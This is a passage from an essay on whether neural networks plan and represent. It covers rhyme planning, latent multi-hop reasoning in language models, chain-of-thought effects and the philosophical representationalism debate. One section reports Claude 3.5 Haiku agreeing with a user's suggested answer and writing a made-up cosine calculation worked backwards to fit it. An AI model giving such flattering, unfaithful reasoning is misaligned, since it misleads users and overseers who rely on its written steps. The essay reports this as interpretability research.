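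Nainani and colleagues count a line as planned only if the model has a feature for a particular later word, which helps explain why they found no planning in a couplet by Gemma-2-2B. Given the line about the carrot, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached the last word, where sounds from the first line combined with the idea of having to grab something. Maar and colleagues accept any influence from the rhyme sound, so they might have counted the same line as planned. A single couplet is also weak evidence of how often the model improvises.

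### Planning in some tasks and not in others

The same small model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. Nainani and colleagues looked for features that promote a word the model has not yet written. They counted such a feature as part of a plan if suppressing it early changed the next token, changed at least one token in between, and removed the later word from the text.

One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second value. Python counts from zero, so the program must call that value item 1. A feature promoting "1" was active well before the model wrote the number. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket early and left out the instruction to sort by the second value. This fits their definition of planning, but the prompt asks for the second value, so the feature may represent that request in Python's numbering, which the model needs at several points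 in the program.

The researchers examined 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and left the other 36 unclassified. Some cases were unclear because the later word was already in the prompt, or because suppressing a feature made the model write nonsense. They found no clear rule for which tasks led to planning.

Nainani and colleagues also gave the 24 classified tasks to the base model, which had not had instruction tuning (further training that teaches a model to follow requests). It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it seemed to prepare for two different formulas at once and followed the wrong one. Suppressing the feature for the wrong formula led it to the right answer. They conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but does not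 create the ability to plan. The planning tasks may also have been harder. Maar and colleagues likewise found that instruction-tuned models usually scored higher on their measures of planning.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason ordinary training might encourage so little planning. During training, a model predicts each token of an existing text. If it fails to predict "an", it still receives "an" as the next token and can go on to predict "accountant" as if it had chosen the right article. When it writes its own text, it has to continue from its own mistakes. Training a model on text it has produced itself, as reinforcement learning often does, might therefore encourage more planning for later words. Neither their experiments nor Ma and Rui's test this explanation directly, and Ma and Rui do not establish what makes Gemma-3-27B different from the other models.

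## Multi-step inference, unwritten and written

A language model that plans a rhyme eventually writes the planned word, but in other tasks it may use a step that it never writes. For example, to complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", most people would first work out that the state is Texas. The word "Texas" is in neither the question nor the answer, so a model that uses this step has to do so by unwritten reasoning, in its activations alone. Researchers call this a two-hop question because it combines the fact that Dallas is in Texas with the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas.

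### Texas, between Dallas and Austin

A model could answer by retrieving Texas and then its capital, or it could rely on a learned association. Many texts mention Dallas and Austin together, so "Dallas" and "capital" may be enough to make "Austin" likely. In that case the answer is a cached response, and the model needs no stand-in for Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues, who found the "rabbit" plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, used the same tracing method on this question. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and added California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". An association between Dallas and Austin can't explain the changed answer, because Dallas was still in the question.

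The result is good evidence that Haiku can use an inner stand-in for a state to find its capital, but weaker evidence that it usually does so. Lindsey and colleagues also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one, and a strong enough intervention might override an association that normally contributes much to the answer.

### Recalling the middle item and using it

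A year earlier, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, had looked for such steps in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 questions of 52 types. One question was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The middle item is Stevie Wonder, whose mother was Lula.

To see whether a model recalls Wonder, they took its activations x at the end of the song title and passed them to the part of the model that predicts words. This gave a recall score,

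R(x) = log p(first token of "Stevie Wonder" | x).

In 71 per cent of cases in the smallest model and 78 per cent in the largest, the score at the best layer was higher when the question named "Superstition" than when it named "Thriller". Chance would give 50 per cent.

They then tested whether the recall affects the answer. They moved the activations slightly in the direction that raises the score fastest,

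x′ = x + α∇R(x),

and checked whether the model's predictions became more like its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer they did so in 64, 65 and 61 per cent of cases, from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models were therefore better at recalling the middle item, but no better at using it.

Both tests count any change in the right direction as a success, however small. The averages also combine very different results for different types of question. For questions about the president of the country with a particular national anthem, both steps succeeded in more than 80 per cent of cases in all three models.

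Yang and colleagues point out that if a model stores the answers to two-step questions separately, editing one fact inside it will leave those answers unchanged, much as the cached policy in the house example stayed the same after the news about room D. They cite several studies in which edits did not spread to related facts. This result is consistent with separately stored answers, but an edit could also fail to spread because the model holds several copies of the fact and the researchers changed only one.

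A correct answer is poor evidence that a model reasoned in two steps if the first and last items often occur together in training texts. In later tests, Yang and others left out questions where this was likely. When the best models had both facts, they could combine them in about 80 per cent of questions whose middle item was a country. The figure was about 5 per cent when the middle item was a year, as in "Which country hosted the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?"

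Testing models on invented facts rules out shortcuts more strictly, because no earlier text could have contained the combined answers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports results for Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o after training on fictional facts. The models did well at combining two invented facts when they could write the middle item, but failed when they could not. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one without writing the middle item, and since nobody had written down that combination, they must have worked it out. So unwritten two-step inference does occur, but it was unreliable in these models.

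### Second steps that begin too late

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) suggests one reason for the failures. The researchers studied six models with questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", whose middle item is John Lennon and whose answer is Yoko Ono. They dropped the question if a model still answered "Yoko Ono" when they removed "Imagine" or "the performer of". To find out what the activations at a word represented, they inserted those activations into a second prompt that led the model to describe some person or thing, and read what it wrote.

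In questions that the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the stages came at these layers on average.

1. The middle item became readable at the last word of the first step, here "Imagine", around layer 8.
2. Information needed for the answer moved from there to the last word of the question around layer 15.
3. The answer became readable at that last word around layer 17.

The middle item was readable at the first of these words in about half of the questions. In the rest, the model may have reached its answer another way, or the method may have missed the item.

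A model looks up facts in particular layers, and a forward pass can't return to a layer it has left. If the first step of an inference finishes late, the remaining layers may not contain the second fact. Biran and colleagues tested this on questions where a model had both facts separately but failed to combine them. They copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, at the same word, and let the run continue. At least one such copy produced the right answer in 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the word.

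These figures are generous, because a question counted as a success if the transplant worked for any pair of layers. A 40-layer model has up to 780 pairs (40 × 39 / 2), and a few might work by luck. But transplants into the highest layers did not help, as one would expect if the model needs enough layers after the transplant to finish. The evidence on timing is mixed. In four of the six models, the middle item became readable later in questions the model got wrong than in those it got right, and in the other two it became readable slightly earlier.

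*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the steps follow the order of the layers at all. In *Hopping Too Late*, the middle item became readable at the last word of the question in a later layer than the answer, on average, in three of the four LLaMA models. This suggests that the two-step account describes only part of what happens. It doesn't contradict that account, because the middle item had been readable much earlier at another word, and the averages come from different sets of questions.

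### Climbing a tree from the goal

Researchers have followed a chain of inference layer by layer in a much smaller network. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths through branching trees of 16 nodes. The input lists every link in the tree in random order, followed by the goal and the root, and the network outputs the path from the root to the goal. It solved 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

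For example, in a smaller tree, node 1 is the root and leads to 2 and 3, node 2 leads to 4 and 5, and node 5 leads to 6 and 7. If the goal is 7, the path is 1, 2, 5, 7. At the root, the network has to choose 2 over 3, although neither link from the root goes directly to 7.

1. In the first layer, the network attaches the start of each link to its end, so the token for 7 in the link from 5 to 7 now also carries 5. It also copies the goal, 7, to the last position in the input.
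2. In the second layer, the last position looks for the link that ends in 7 and copies its start, 5.
3. In the third layer, it looks for the link that ends in 5 and copies 2.
4. In the fourth layer, it looks for the link that ends in 2 and finds 1, where the path begins. The network therefore writes 2.

The network chooses each later node in the same way, in a new forward pass.

To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced an attention head's output with the same head's output from a different tree that had the same node at the same distance above the goal. If the head only supplies that node, the replacement should make no difference. It made almost no difference for paths of up to five steps, the most that the last five layers can climb. This test is more demanding than ordinary patching because it checks predictions about which changes will leave the answer unchanged as well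 as which will alter it.

For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores the resulting stretches of path at positions whose own contents it no longer uses, such as commas, and then joins them. Replacing the stored stretches had no effect on paths of up to four steps but a large effect on those longer than five. If these methods fail, the network falls back on a heuristic of favouring a next node that has further branches. A single network can therefore combine a real multi-step procedure with a shallow rule.

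The tree network needs less information from outside its input than a model answering the Dallas question. Its input contains every link, so it only has to work out which ones matter, whereas the model has to retrieve Texas from what it learned in training. The network also learned a single artificial task, and its designers warn that large language models may not solve that task in the same way.

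### What newer models do without writing

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested newer models than those in the 2024 studies on questions with two to four steps. He made each model answer immediately, without written reasoning (usually called a chain of thought). For one question, the model had to name the state flower of the US state whose number in the order of joining the union equals Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod.

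In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) chose facts that were unlikely to appear together in training texts and arranged the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5 per cent.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Many of Greenblatt's middle items are numbers or years, so the improvement includes a kind of question that most earlier models had failed on. But newer models aren't always better, since Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. Gemini's scores also need some caution because its written reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt began its answers for it and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong, but he sees a small chance that some reasoning took place without appearing in the response.

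On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance. If each added step reduced Gemini's success rate by the same proportion as the fall from 60 to 34 per cent, it would have scored about 19 per cent on four steps. The actual drop was sharper, as one would expect if the model runs out of layers, though the four-step questions may also be harder in other ways.

Recalling several facts independently seems easier than using one fact to find the next. Opus 4.5 correctly added the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death in all 128 attempts. But when Greenblatt asked for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, it failed all 128 times. The answer is lead, element 82. Gemini 3 Pro got this question right 80 per cent of the time.

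Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 tables containing the facts it needed, such as the Nobel prizewinner for each year. When he repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered every two-step and three-step question correctly, and more than 75 per cent of the four-step ones. It still had to work out the intermediate answers without writing them down. The model could link several facts when they were all in its input, so the main difficulty seems to be retrieving facts from the weights.

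The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini depend partly on filler. Greenblatt placed the numbers from 1 to 300 before the answer. These numbers contain no information about the question, but adding them raised Gemini's score on three-step questions from 18 to 34 per cent and Opus 4's score on two-step questions from 17 to 31 per cent. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, he reports a smaller gain for Opus 4.5 on mathematics, from 45 to 51 per cent.

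Filler in the prompt gives a transformer more positions at which to compute, but no more layers. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines the opaque serial depth of a computation as the longest chain of operations that does not pass through something people can read, such as a written word. Filler does not lengthen that chain. The extra positions may let a model work on several parts of a problem in parallel, as the tree network does at its commas, but Greenblatt's scores alone can't show whether this happens.

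### Steps that a model could put into words

A step can be unwritten and still be one that the model could easily write. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method for finding such states, called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. In outline, the lens uses an average,

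J = E[∂y/∂h],

where h is the activations at some point in the model, y is its later output and the average covers many contexts. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, this identifies the concepts that the activations are "poised to verbalize". The researchers call the resulting set of states the J-space. It lies in a band of middle layers, according to Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*.

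Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that the J-space works like the global workspace that some neuroscientists attribute to the brain. On that theory, people can describe, control and deliberately reason with a small part of the brain's activity, while the rest runs automatically. If this is right, an internal state that stands in for Texas might be available for many purposes, such as naming Texas, finding its capital or comparing it with another state. It would then be a better candidate for Haugeland's general representational scheme than an internal state that only triggered "Austin".

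The lens selects states by their effect on words, so it may miss those that help a model reason but have no close equivalent in words. It also averages over many contexts, so it can't show by itself that a state affected a particular answer. That takes an intervention like the one with California. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so researchers outside Anthropic can at least check how the method works. It adds that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

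Dehaene and Naccache are outside experts who work on global workspace theory, but their commentary is not wholly independent. They exchanged questions with Jack Lindsey, one of the paper's authors, before the paper was finished, and it changed partly in response to those questions.

### When the step is on the page

Language models often write out several steps before they answer. If a model writes "Dallas is in Texas", the word "Texas" becomes part of its input, and it then only has to answer a one-step question about the capital of Texas. Writing has much the same effect as the transplants in *Hopping Too Late*, because it returns a result from the last layer to the first. Biran and colleagues expect written reasoning to work far better than transplants.

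*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a single-layer transformer can find paths in trees like those in the six-layer network's task if it writes out its steps. Each step from the goal back to the root takes one look-up, because the transformer only has to find the link that ends in the node it has just written. To give the path from root to goal, it first writes the path backwards and then reverses it. The six-layer network had to write the path forwards from the start, so in the small tree above it had to climb from 7 to 2 before it could write anything.

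Clark's *Beyond the Flesh* (2005) makes an argument that bears on written reasoning. It describes "surrogate situations", in which people use models, diagrams and other symbols to deal with things that are not there. An architect can't walk around a house that nobody has built, but can move the walls of a scale model. The architect can see and handle the model, so the skills people use on present things apply to it. Clark thought language was the most powerful support of this kind.

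On this view, the written word "Texas" plays the role that Clark and Toribio gave to an inner state. This also fits Facchin's point about informative surroundings, except that here the model produces those surroundings itself. Anti-representationalists can readily accept this account because the stand-in is public.

In one respect, a language model depends on written text more than a person does. Someone doing long division on paper can carry a digit in their head without writing it down. A standard transformer also reuses activations from earlier tokens, but the text fully determines them. A program could delete them all, run the model on the same text and get them back, apart from tiny rounding differences. These activations can still affect the model's answer. For example, the question determined the Texas features in Haiku, and those features guided the answer.

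### Whether the writing drives the answer

The experiments with invented facts give the clearest evidence that writing helps. *Think Fast* (2026) covers a much wider range of tasks, extending Greenblatt's work to 43 sets of tests. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Without written reasoning, the horizon was only about a minute for GPT-4o and roughly three minutes for GPT-5.5.

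Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the growth of time horizons without written reasoning with an earlier estimate for software tasks on which models could write out their reasoning. The horizon doubled every 373 days without written reasoning and every 182 days with it. At these rates, two years would increase the first horizon about fourfold and the second about sixteenfold. Redwood Research concludes that most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning.

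That conclusion is plausible, but the two estimates come from different kinds of task, so the comparison is rough. Redwood Research also accepts that some of its questions test factual recall, so better memory may account for part of the growth measured without written reasoning. Readers of *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons* pointed out that Claude had estimated many of the human times. Using only times measured on people gives a similar doubling time, 349 days, but with a confidence interval of 166 to 1,883 days.

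Meaningless filler can also raise a model's score, so better scores with writing don't show that the words matter. A more direct test is to alter the words. If someone changed "Texas" to "California" in a model's notes and it then answered "Sacramento", the answer would depend on the notes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tried similar changes, cutting models' written reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. The answers depended heavily on the text in some tasks and very little in others. The extra tokens alone did not seem to explain the benefit of writing. The models tested are now old, so these results are a poor guide to how often current models' answers depend on what they write.

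Lindsey and colleagues found both patterns in Haiku. When they asked for a calculation with an easy square root, the model worked out the root, wrote it down and used it. They then asked for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. Haiku could not calculate the cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied by five and agreed that the answer was 4. Their tracing showed that the model had taken the 4 from the text of the prompt and worked backwards to a cosine that would produce it, so the written calculation was a result of the answer.

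These findings are consistent if writing out the intermediate step matters most when a model can't make the inference in one pass. A model that can already get from Dallas to Austin may write "Texas" without needing to. When a model has to combine two invented facts, its answer seems to depend on the step it writes down.

### Choosing and reading what is written

A representationalist can reply that someone doing long division on paper still has to choose which figures to write and respond to them correctly. Similarly, when a model writes "Texas", the forward pass that produces the word does not have it in its input. The next pass does, but it still has to supply the capital, "Austin". Writing breaks a long unwritten inference into shorter ones, but each shorter one still depends on the model's internal states.

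An anti-representationalist has a good explanation of how a model could answer the Dallas question by writing out the intermediate step. The question asks for the state containing Dallas, which may be enough to prompt "Texas" as a learned response, and the written "Texas" may then prompt "Austin" in the same way. The model could thus answer a question it has never seen by linking two cached responses, without working anything out, much as Facchin's traveller reaches the cathedral by following one sign after another.

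This answer is less convincing when the choice of what to write depends on later steps. In the tree task, a transformer that writes the path backwards from the goal needs only a simple response at each node, and training could teach it to start there. A transformer that writes the same path forwards has to find the right branch before it writes its first node, so it has to work out several steps ahead without writing them.

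## Do the findings settle the dispute?

None of the experiments on chess, Sokoban or language models leads directly to a conclusion about minds. Arguing from these networks to inner representations in general requires five premises.

1. The networks solve representation-hungry problems.
2. They solve them with inner stand-ins and not just with heuristics.
3. The stand-ins are representations in the disputed sense, so they have content and can be right or wrong.
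4. What goes on in such networks is relevant to cognition.
5. What holds for some systems bears on cognition in general.

A critic needs to reject only one of these claims. Facchin questions whether the problems are representation-hungry at all, while many enactivists would start by denying that a network thinks.

### What the board already contains

A chess position and the rules together fix whether a rook can give mate two moves later. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, gives an exact way to put this. If B is the board and F is the answer to the question about mate, the uncertainty about F that remains for someone who has B is

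H(F | B) = Σ P(b) Σ P(f | b) log₂(1 / P(f | b)),

where the sums run over the possible boards b and the possible answers f. Each board allows only one answer, so every P(f | b) is 0 or 1 and the total is zero. Now take a macaque facing two rivals, one of which groomed the high-ranking female last week. If nothing in view shows which one did, each has a probability of ½, and one bit of uncertainty remains (log₂ 2 = 1). That bit has to come from inside the macaque, whereas nothing is missing from Leela's input.

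This seems to favour Facchin. He holds that surroundings usually provide information about absent targets, directly or indirectly, and he adds in a footnote that the indirect route may involve only causal steps that represent nothing. An anti-representationalist could regard Leela's 15 layers as 15 such steps.

But zero uncertainty is a very weak kind of availability. A coded letter and its key leave no uncertainty about the message, and the numerals in a long multiplication leave none about the product, yet someone still has to decode the letter and calculate the product. Facchin's best examples require much less work. A traveller who can read, for instance, needs only to glance at a sign for the metro.

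Ecological psychologists have a stricter idea of availability, on which present light can specify even a future event. Davies-Barton, Raja and colleagues, in *Debt-free intelligence*, give the example of a variable called tau. Suppose a ball of width w is at distance d and approaches at speed v. It fills an angle α of roughly w/d in the field of view, and this angle grows at the rate wv/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

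τ = α / (dα/dt) = d/v,

which is the time left before the ball arrives. For a ball 20 metres away that approaches at 10 metres a second, τ is two seconds. The catcher doesn't need to work out the ball's size, distance or speed, because the ratio is there in the light.

Chess would be no more representation-hungry than catching a ball if some ratio of this kind marked every board with a forced mate. The evidence suggests that none does, though not conclusively. A much smaller network failed the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, but they had chosen those puzzles because it failed them. Probes of the Sokoban board also did badly, but they were a weak baseline. Still, both cases contrast with the sonar echoes, which a network with no hidden layer could classify well.

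A footnote in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) suggests that Gibson might have welcomed deep networks, since they extract much more information from images alone than some vision scientists had thought possible. However, a deep network extracts this information by recoding the image many times, and Gibson's theory of direct perception was meant to do without such recoding. The success of deep networks shows that the information is in the image, but not that a perceiver can pick it up directly.

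The look-ahead problems therefore seem representation-hungry in both of Clark and Toribio's senses. The mate is absent because it hasn't happened yet. Its signs on the board are also abstract, because the many positions that allow a mate in two share no visible feature.

It is better to identify a problem's target by what success depends on than by the input and output alone. The knight sacrifice on g6 wins because the rook can then give mate on h4, and it would be a blunder if the rook could not. A critic may object that the network only has to turn the board in front of it into a move, and that the future mate comes in only through the observer's description. But by that reasoning no problem would be representation-hungry, since even buying coffee beans for tomorrow could be described as turning a shelf into a purchase.

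The language tasks differ in how representation-hungry they are. A model that has to match a rhyme can look back at the sound, so its problem may be hardly more representation-hungry than finding the metro. Haiku can't find Texas in the question about Dallas, so its problem is more like the macaque's than Leela's.

### The same rhyme by different means

Clark and Toribio inferred internal representations from success at representation-hungry problems. The couplet experiments offer a rare chance to check this type of inference. Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B can all write rhyming couplets, and in all three a probe can predict the upcoming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced those activations, only Gemma's rhyme reliably changed. They suggest that in the other models, attention at the line break may simply collect information about the rhyme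 word that no later computation uses.

Three networks do the same task, but only one relies on a stand-in that it has prepared in advance, so the task does not determine the mechanism. Success at a representation-hungry problem therefore does not prove that a network has an inner representation of the target. The finding also slightly weakens the modest version of the argument, which treats success as an initial reason to expect such a representation. That reason counts for less if it can mislead in a case that someone has checked.

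The contrast fits Facchin's view rather well, since two of the three systems, Qwen and Llama, leave the information in their surroundings until they need it. A representationalist can rightly answer that these two also use an inner state, the sound they store at the rhyme word, and merely keep it in a different place. But the word itself remains in the input throughout, so the models are drawing on something still present.

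For the same reason, it would be a mistake to generalise from rhyme to every representation-hungry problem. A more damaging result would be a network that reliably combined two separately learned facts, such as where Dallas is and what the capital of Texas is, without any inner state for the item that connects them, here Texas. Biran and colleagues often failed to find the connecting item, which is consistent with such a case but does not establish one.

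The remaining evidence supports the premise about stand-ins only for some networks and on some occasions. The Sokoban agent builds a route and uses it. Leela uses information about later moves, but it may do so through a collection of tactical rules. The tree network climbs from the goal one step at a time and falls back on a shallow rule when the path is long. These findings are too limited to support the general claim that networks solve representation-hungry problems with internal models, or the general claim that they rely on heuristics.

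### Direct fit

*Direct Fit to Nature* (2020), by Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein, which Davies-Barton and colleagues quote at length, gives a general reason to doubt that networks model the world. It argues that both brains and artificial networks learn by fitting a huge number of adjustable weights to a huge number of examples, "without explicitly modeling the underlying generative structure of the world". The textbook objection is that a system with so many weights will memorise its examples and fail on new ones. Hasson and his co-authors reply that this matters much less when the examples cover the whole range of situations the system will meet.

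For example, suppose a learner has to predict y from x, where the true rule is y = x². The learner has no information about squaring and joins neighbouring examples with straight lines.

- If its examples are at x = 1 and x = 3, it predicts 5 at x = 2, where the true value is 4.
- If they are at 1.9 and 2.1, it predicts 4.01, which is nearly right.
- If it extends the line between 1.9 and 2.1 as far as x = 10, it predicts about 36, and the true value is 100.

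A network can fill gaps between close examples (interpolation) well without having learned the underlying rule, but it needs the rule to go beyond those examples (extrapolation) well. Hasson and his co-authors call interpolation a "mindless yet powerful form of generalization". On this view, a chess network trained on billions of estimates may never be given a position far from all its training examples.

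Direct fit, or interpolation between training examples, is a serious alternative explanation for the chess and language results, because it is hard to tell how far a new position or sentence is from the training data. The Sokoban agent allows a better test, because researchers could give it larger boards than any in its training. A network that only interpolated would not be expected to cope with them. The agent solved some of the larger levels, and it handled longer courses after Taufeeque and colleagues repaired its weights. The same kernels extend a route by one square anywhere on the board, so they also work in areas that did not exist in training. However, the unrepaired network failed most of the levels that were larger in both dimensions, as direct fit would predict.

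The two accounts may not conflict, because direct fit describes how training works, while experiments such as those on Sokoban concern what training has produced. Natural selection proceeds without understanding optics, yet it has produced eyes with lenses. A mindless fitting process could likewise produce a mechanism that works out the result of a push, if that is a good way to fit the examples. Davies-Barton and colleagues stress the word "explicitly" in the passage they quote. By their account, Hasson and his co-authors deny only that one has to describe a network as having learned a model, not that one can.

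Davies-Barton and colleagues took the idea further in 2024 by applying it to autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input x to its output through a narrow middle layer,

m = f(x), x̂ = g(m),

where m is the activity of the middle layer, x̂ is the copy, and training adjusts f and g to make the difference between x and x̂ as small as possible. Because m contains fewer numbers than x, the network has to find regularities in its input. Engineers call m a representation.

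Davies-Barton and colleagues think this description creates a problem that Daniel Dennett identified decades ago. Calling a state a message assumes that something can read it. This is a "loan of intelligence", because the theory assumes an intelligence that it still has to explain. Sender and receiver can use Morse code only if both already know it. If the senses send the brain coded messages, the brain must know the code before it has perceived anything. Davies-Barton and colleagues conclude that an autoencoder, which seems to escape this problem by learning from unlabelled examples, never had a code to learn. It adjusts its weights to fit structure already present in the data, much as Gibson thought animals become attuned to structure in light.

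They admit that every autoencoder depends on built-in assumptions, for example, that small changes in the input should make only small changes in what it learns to compute. But they compare these assumptions to the psychologist William Warren's example of a water beetle larva, which finds prey on the surface of a pond by swimming towards the light. This method works because light comes from above where the larva lives, but the larva doesn't have to represent that fact.

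This is a good reason not to credit a network with beliefs about everything its success depends on. But as a reply to the findings on planning, it has the weakness that Clark and Toribio found in the governor, because the middle layer of an autoencoder responds to an input that is there the whole time. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) make a similar point about vision networks that process one image at a time, whose representations "remain tethered to the input". The Sokoban agent's route can improve over several steps while the board stays the same, so its changes do not reflect changes in the surroundings. Davies-Barton and colleagues could answer that attunement may take time, as a ball takes time to roll into a valley. They would still have to identify the structure on the board that the network is becoming attuned to, and for an unsolved level that structure seems to be the solution.

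The researchers don't claim to have settled the dispute. They say a proper test would need a mathematical description of the ecological information in the training data, and they leave open what a network would be interpolating even in the simple case of an approaching ball.

### Being used and doing representational work

Researchers who study networks use the word "representation" freely, but Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models* that they rarely define it. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, finds that neuroscientists also use the term without controversy, while philosophers argue about it. Yetman argues that representation-based processing drives part of what language models do. Whether he is right depends on what a state has to do to count as a representation.

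Nicholas Shea gave one of the most detailed answers in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). On his account, a system must have a task in order to represent anything. Roughly, it must reliably bring about some outcome, and evolution or learning must have favoured it for doing so. An inner state then represents something if it corresponds to that thing and the correspondence explains how the system succeeds at its task. The correspondence may be a correlation, as between smoke and fire, or a structural match, as between a map and a town.

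Shea also requires the system to exploit the correspondence. Suppose the books on someone's shelf happen to stand in order of height, and this order matches the ages of her cousins. The match represents nothing while nobody uses it. She exploits it if she starts consulting the shelf to remember which cousin is older.

Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply a similar account to language models. They require a state to carry information about something in the world, "perhaps through a long and indirect chain", and to have a suitable history of selection. The indirect chain matters because a language model's features for Texas are connected with the place only through the people who wrote its training texts, who had been there or read about it.

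Several of the findings meet these conditions. The route in the Sokoban network corresponds to future pushes, neighbouring squares in the network match neighbouring squares on the floor, the kernels depend on that match, and training favoured those kernels because the resulting routes earned rewards. The criterion also excludes some candidates. A probe can easily read information about the rhyme at Qwen3-32B's line break, but the model apparently doesn't use it, so it doesn't qualify, like the bookshelf before anyone consulted it. This example counts against the common complaint that talk of representation is so permissive that anything qualifies.

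In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argued for a stricter test. To count as a representation, a state has to meet a job description, which means we must be able to explain how it functions as a representation within the system. Being a link in a causal chain is not enough. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the current in the wire correlates with the visitor's arrival, and the household depends on that correlation, but the current only passes the effect of the push along to the bell. By contrast, a walker who traces a route on a map, finds a river in the way and tries another road is using the map in place of the countryside while she works out what to do.

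The findings do not all do equally well by these two standards.

| Inner state | Exploited correspondence (Shea) | More than a causal relay (Ramsey) |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B | apparently not | no |
| Rhyme at the line break in Gemma-3-27B | yes | little sign of it |
| Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku | yes | unclear |
| Information about the third move in Leela | yes | partly |
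| Taxi's position in the random-walk network | yes | mostly |
| Planned route in the Sokoban agent | yes | yes |

The Texas features are a difficult case. They link "Dallas" to "Austin" much as the current links the button to the bell, and swapping them for California features shows only that the connection runs through them. They would look less like a relay if the model also used them for other purposes, as the research on the J-space suggests it might. The Sokoban route is the strongest case for an internal model because the network works on it before moving. It extends the planned route until it hits a wall, then backtracks, much as the walker does with her map.

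The Sokoban agent also bears on a regress that Facchin describes. He argues that representations can't explain how a system selects information, because something else would have to determine which representations the system relies on, and so on without end. In the Sokoban network, competing routes suppress each other and the one with stronger activity is selected. Facchin is therefore right that selection needn't involve a further representation. This stops the regress, but the competing routes may still be representations.

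Content requires the possibility of error, and descriptions can be false in a way that instructions cannot. If a shopper comes home without the milk, the shopper has failed to follow the shopping list, but the list is not false. The Sokoban route is more like a shopping list than a map, since it sets out what the agent will do, and the agent can abandon it without anything having been false. The network's record of where the walls are is closer to a description. Taufeeque and colleagues changed that record to show a wall as open floor, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. This is better evidence of content than a failed plan, because a representationalist can say precisely what was misrepresented, which part of the network misrepresented it, and what the error would lead to.

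### Whose labels are they?

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, offers a way to accept all these explanations without deciding whether the states have content. Richmond thinks that explanations in terms of representation work by letting an investigator project the structure of one thing onto another. Philosophers usually assume instead that such explanations work by ascribing a special property to part of the brain, and then try to say what that property is.

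Richmond imagines someone who finds a computer on a beach and wants to know how it works. She treats its electrical pulses as ones and zeros because this lets her use logic to model the machine. His real-world example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that used gears to calculate the movements of the heavens. Researchers argue about what one of its parts, a pin that slides in a slot, represents. Richmond thinks they are really arguing about which astronomical relationship best models how the part moves, a question that doesn't depend on whether the gears truly represent the moon.

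The labels in a logic circuit can be arbitrary, because nothing in the circuit itself makes one labeling correct. Suppose a component's output voltage is high when both its inputs are high and low otherwise. If high voltage stands for "true", the component computes "and". If low voltage stands for "true", the output is true whenever at least one input is true, so the same component computes "or".

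A critic could say the same about the Sokoban network. When Taufeeque and colleagues call a channel "box-right", they are using the warehouse as a model of the network, and their successful predictions show that it is a good model. But the network is less open to relabelling than the circuit, because its input comes from the board and its output moves the agent. If an investigator swapped the labels for left and right and changed nothing else, her predictions about where the agent will push would fail, because her labels don't determine which pushes follow from which activity.

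The findings leave some room for interpretation about what these networks represent. The same channel could represent that the box will go right, or that the agent should push it right. The "rabbit" features in Haiku may concern the animal, the word, or both. Neuroscientists similarly disagree about whether certain cells in the hippocampus represent where an animal is or where it intends to go. Further experiments can narrow the possible interpretations, though perhaps never to a single one.

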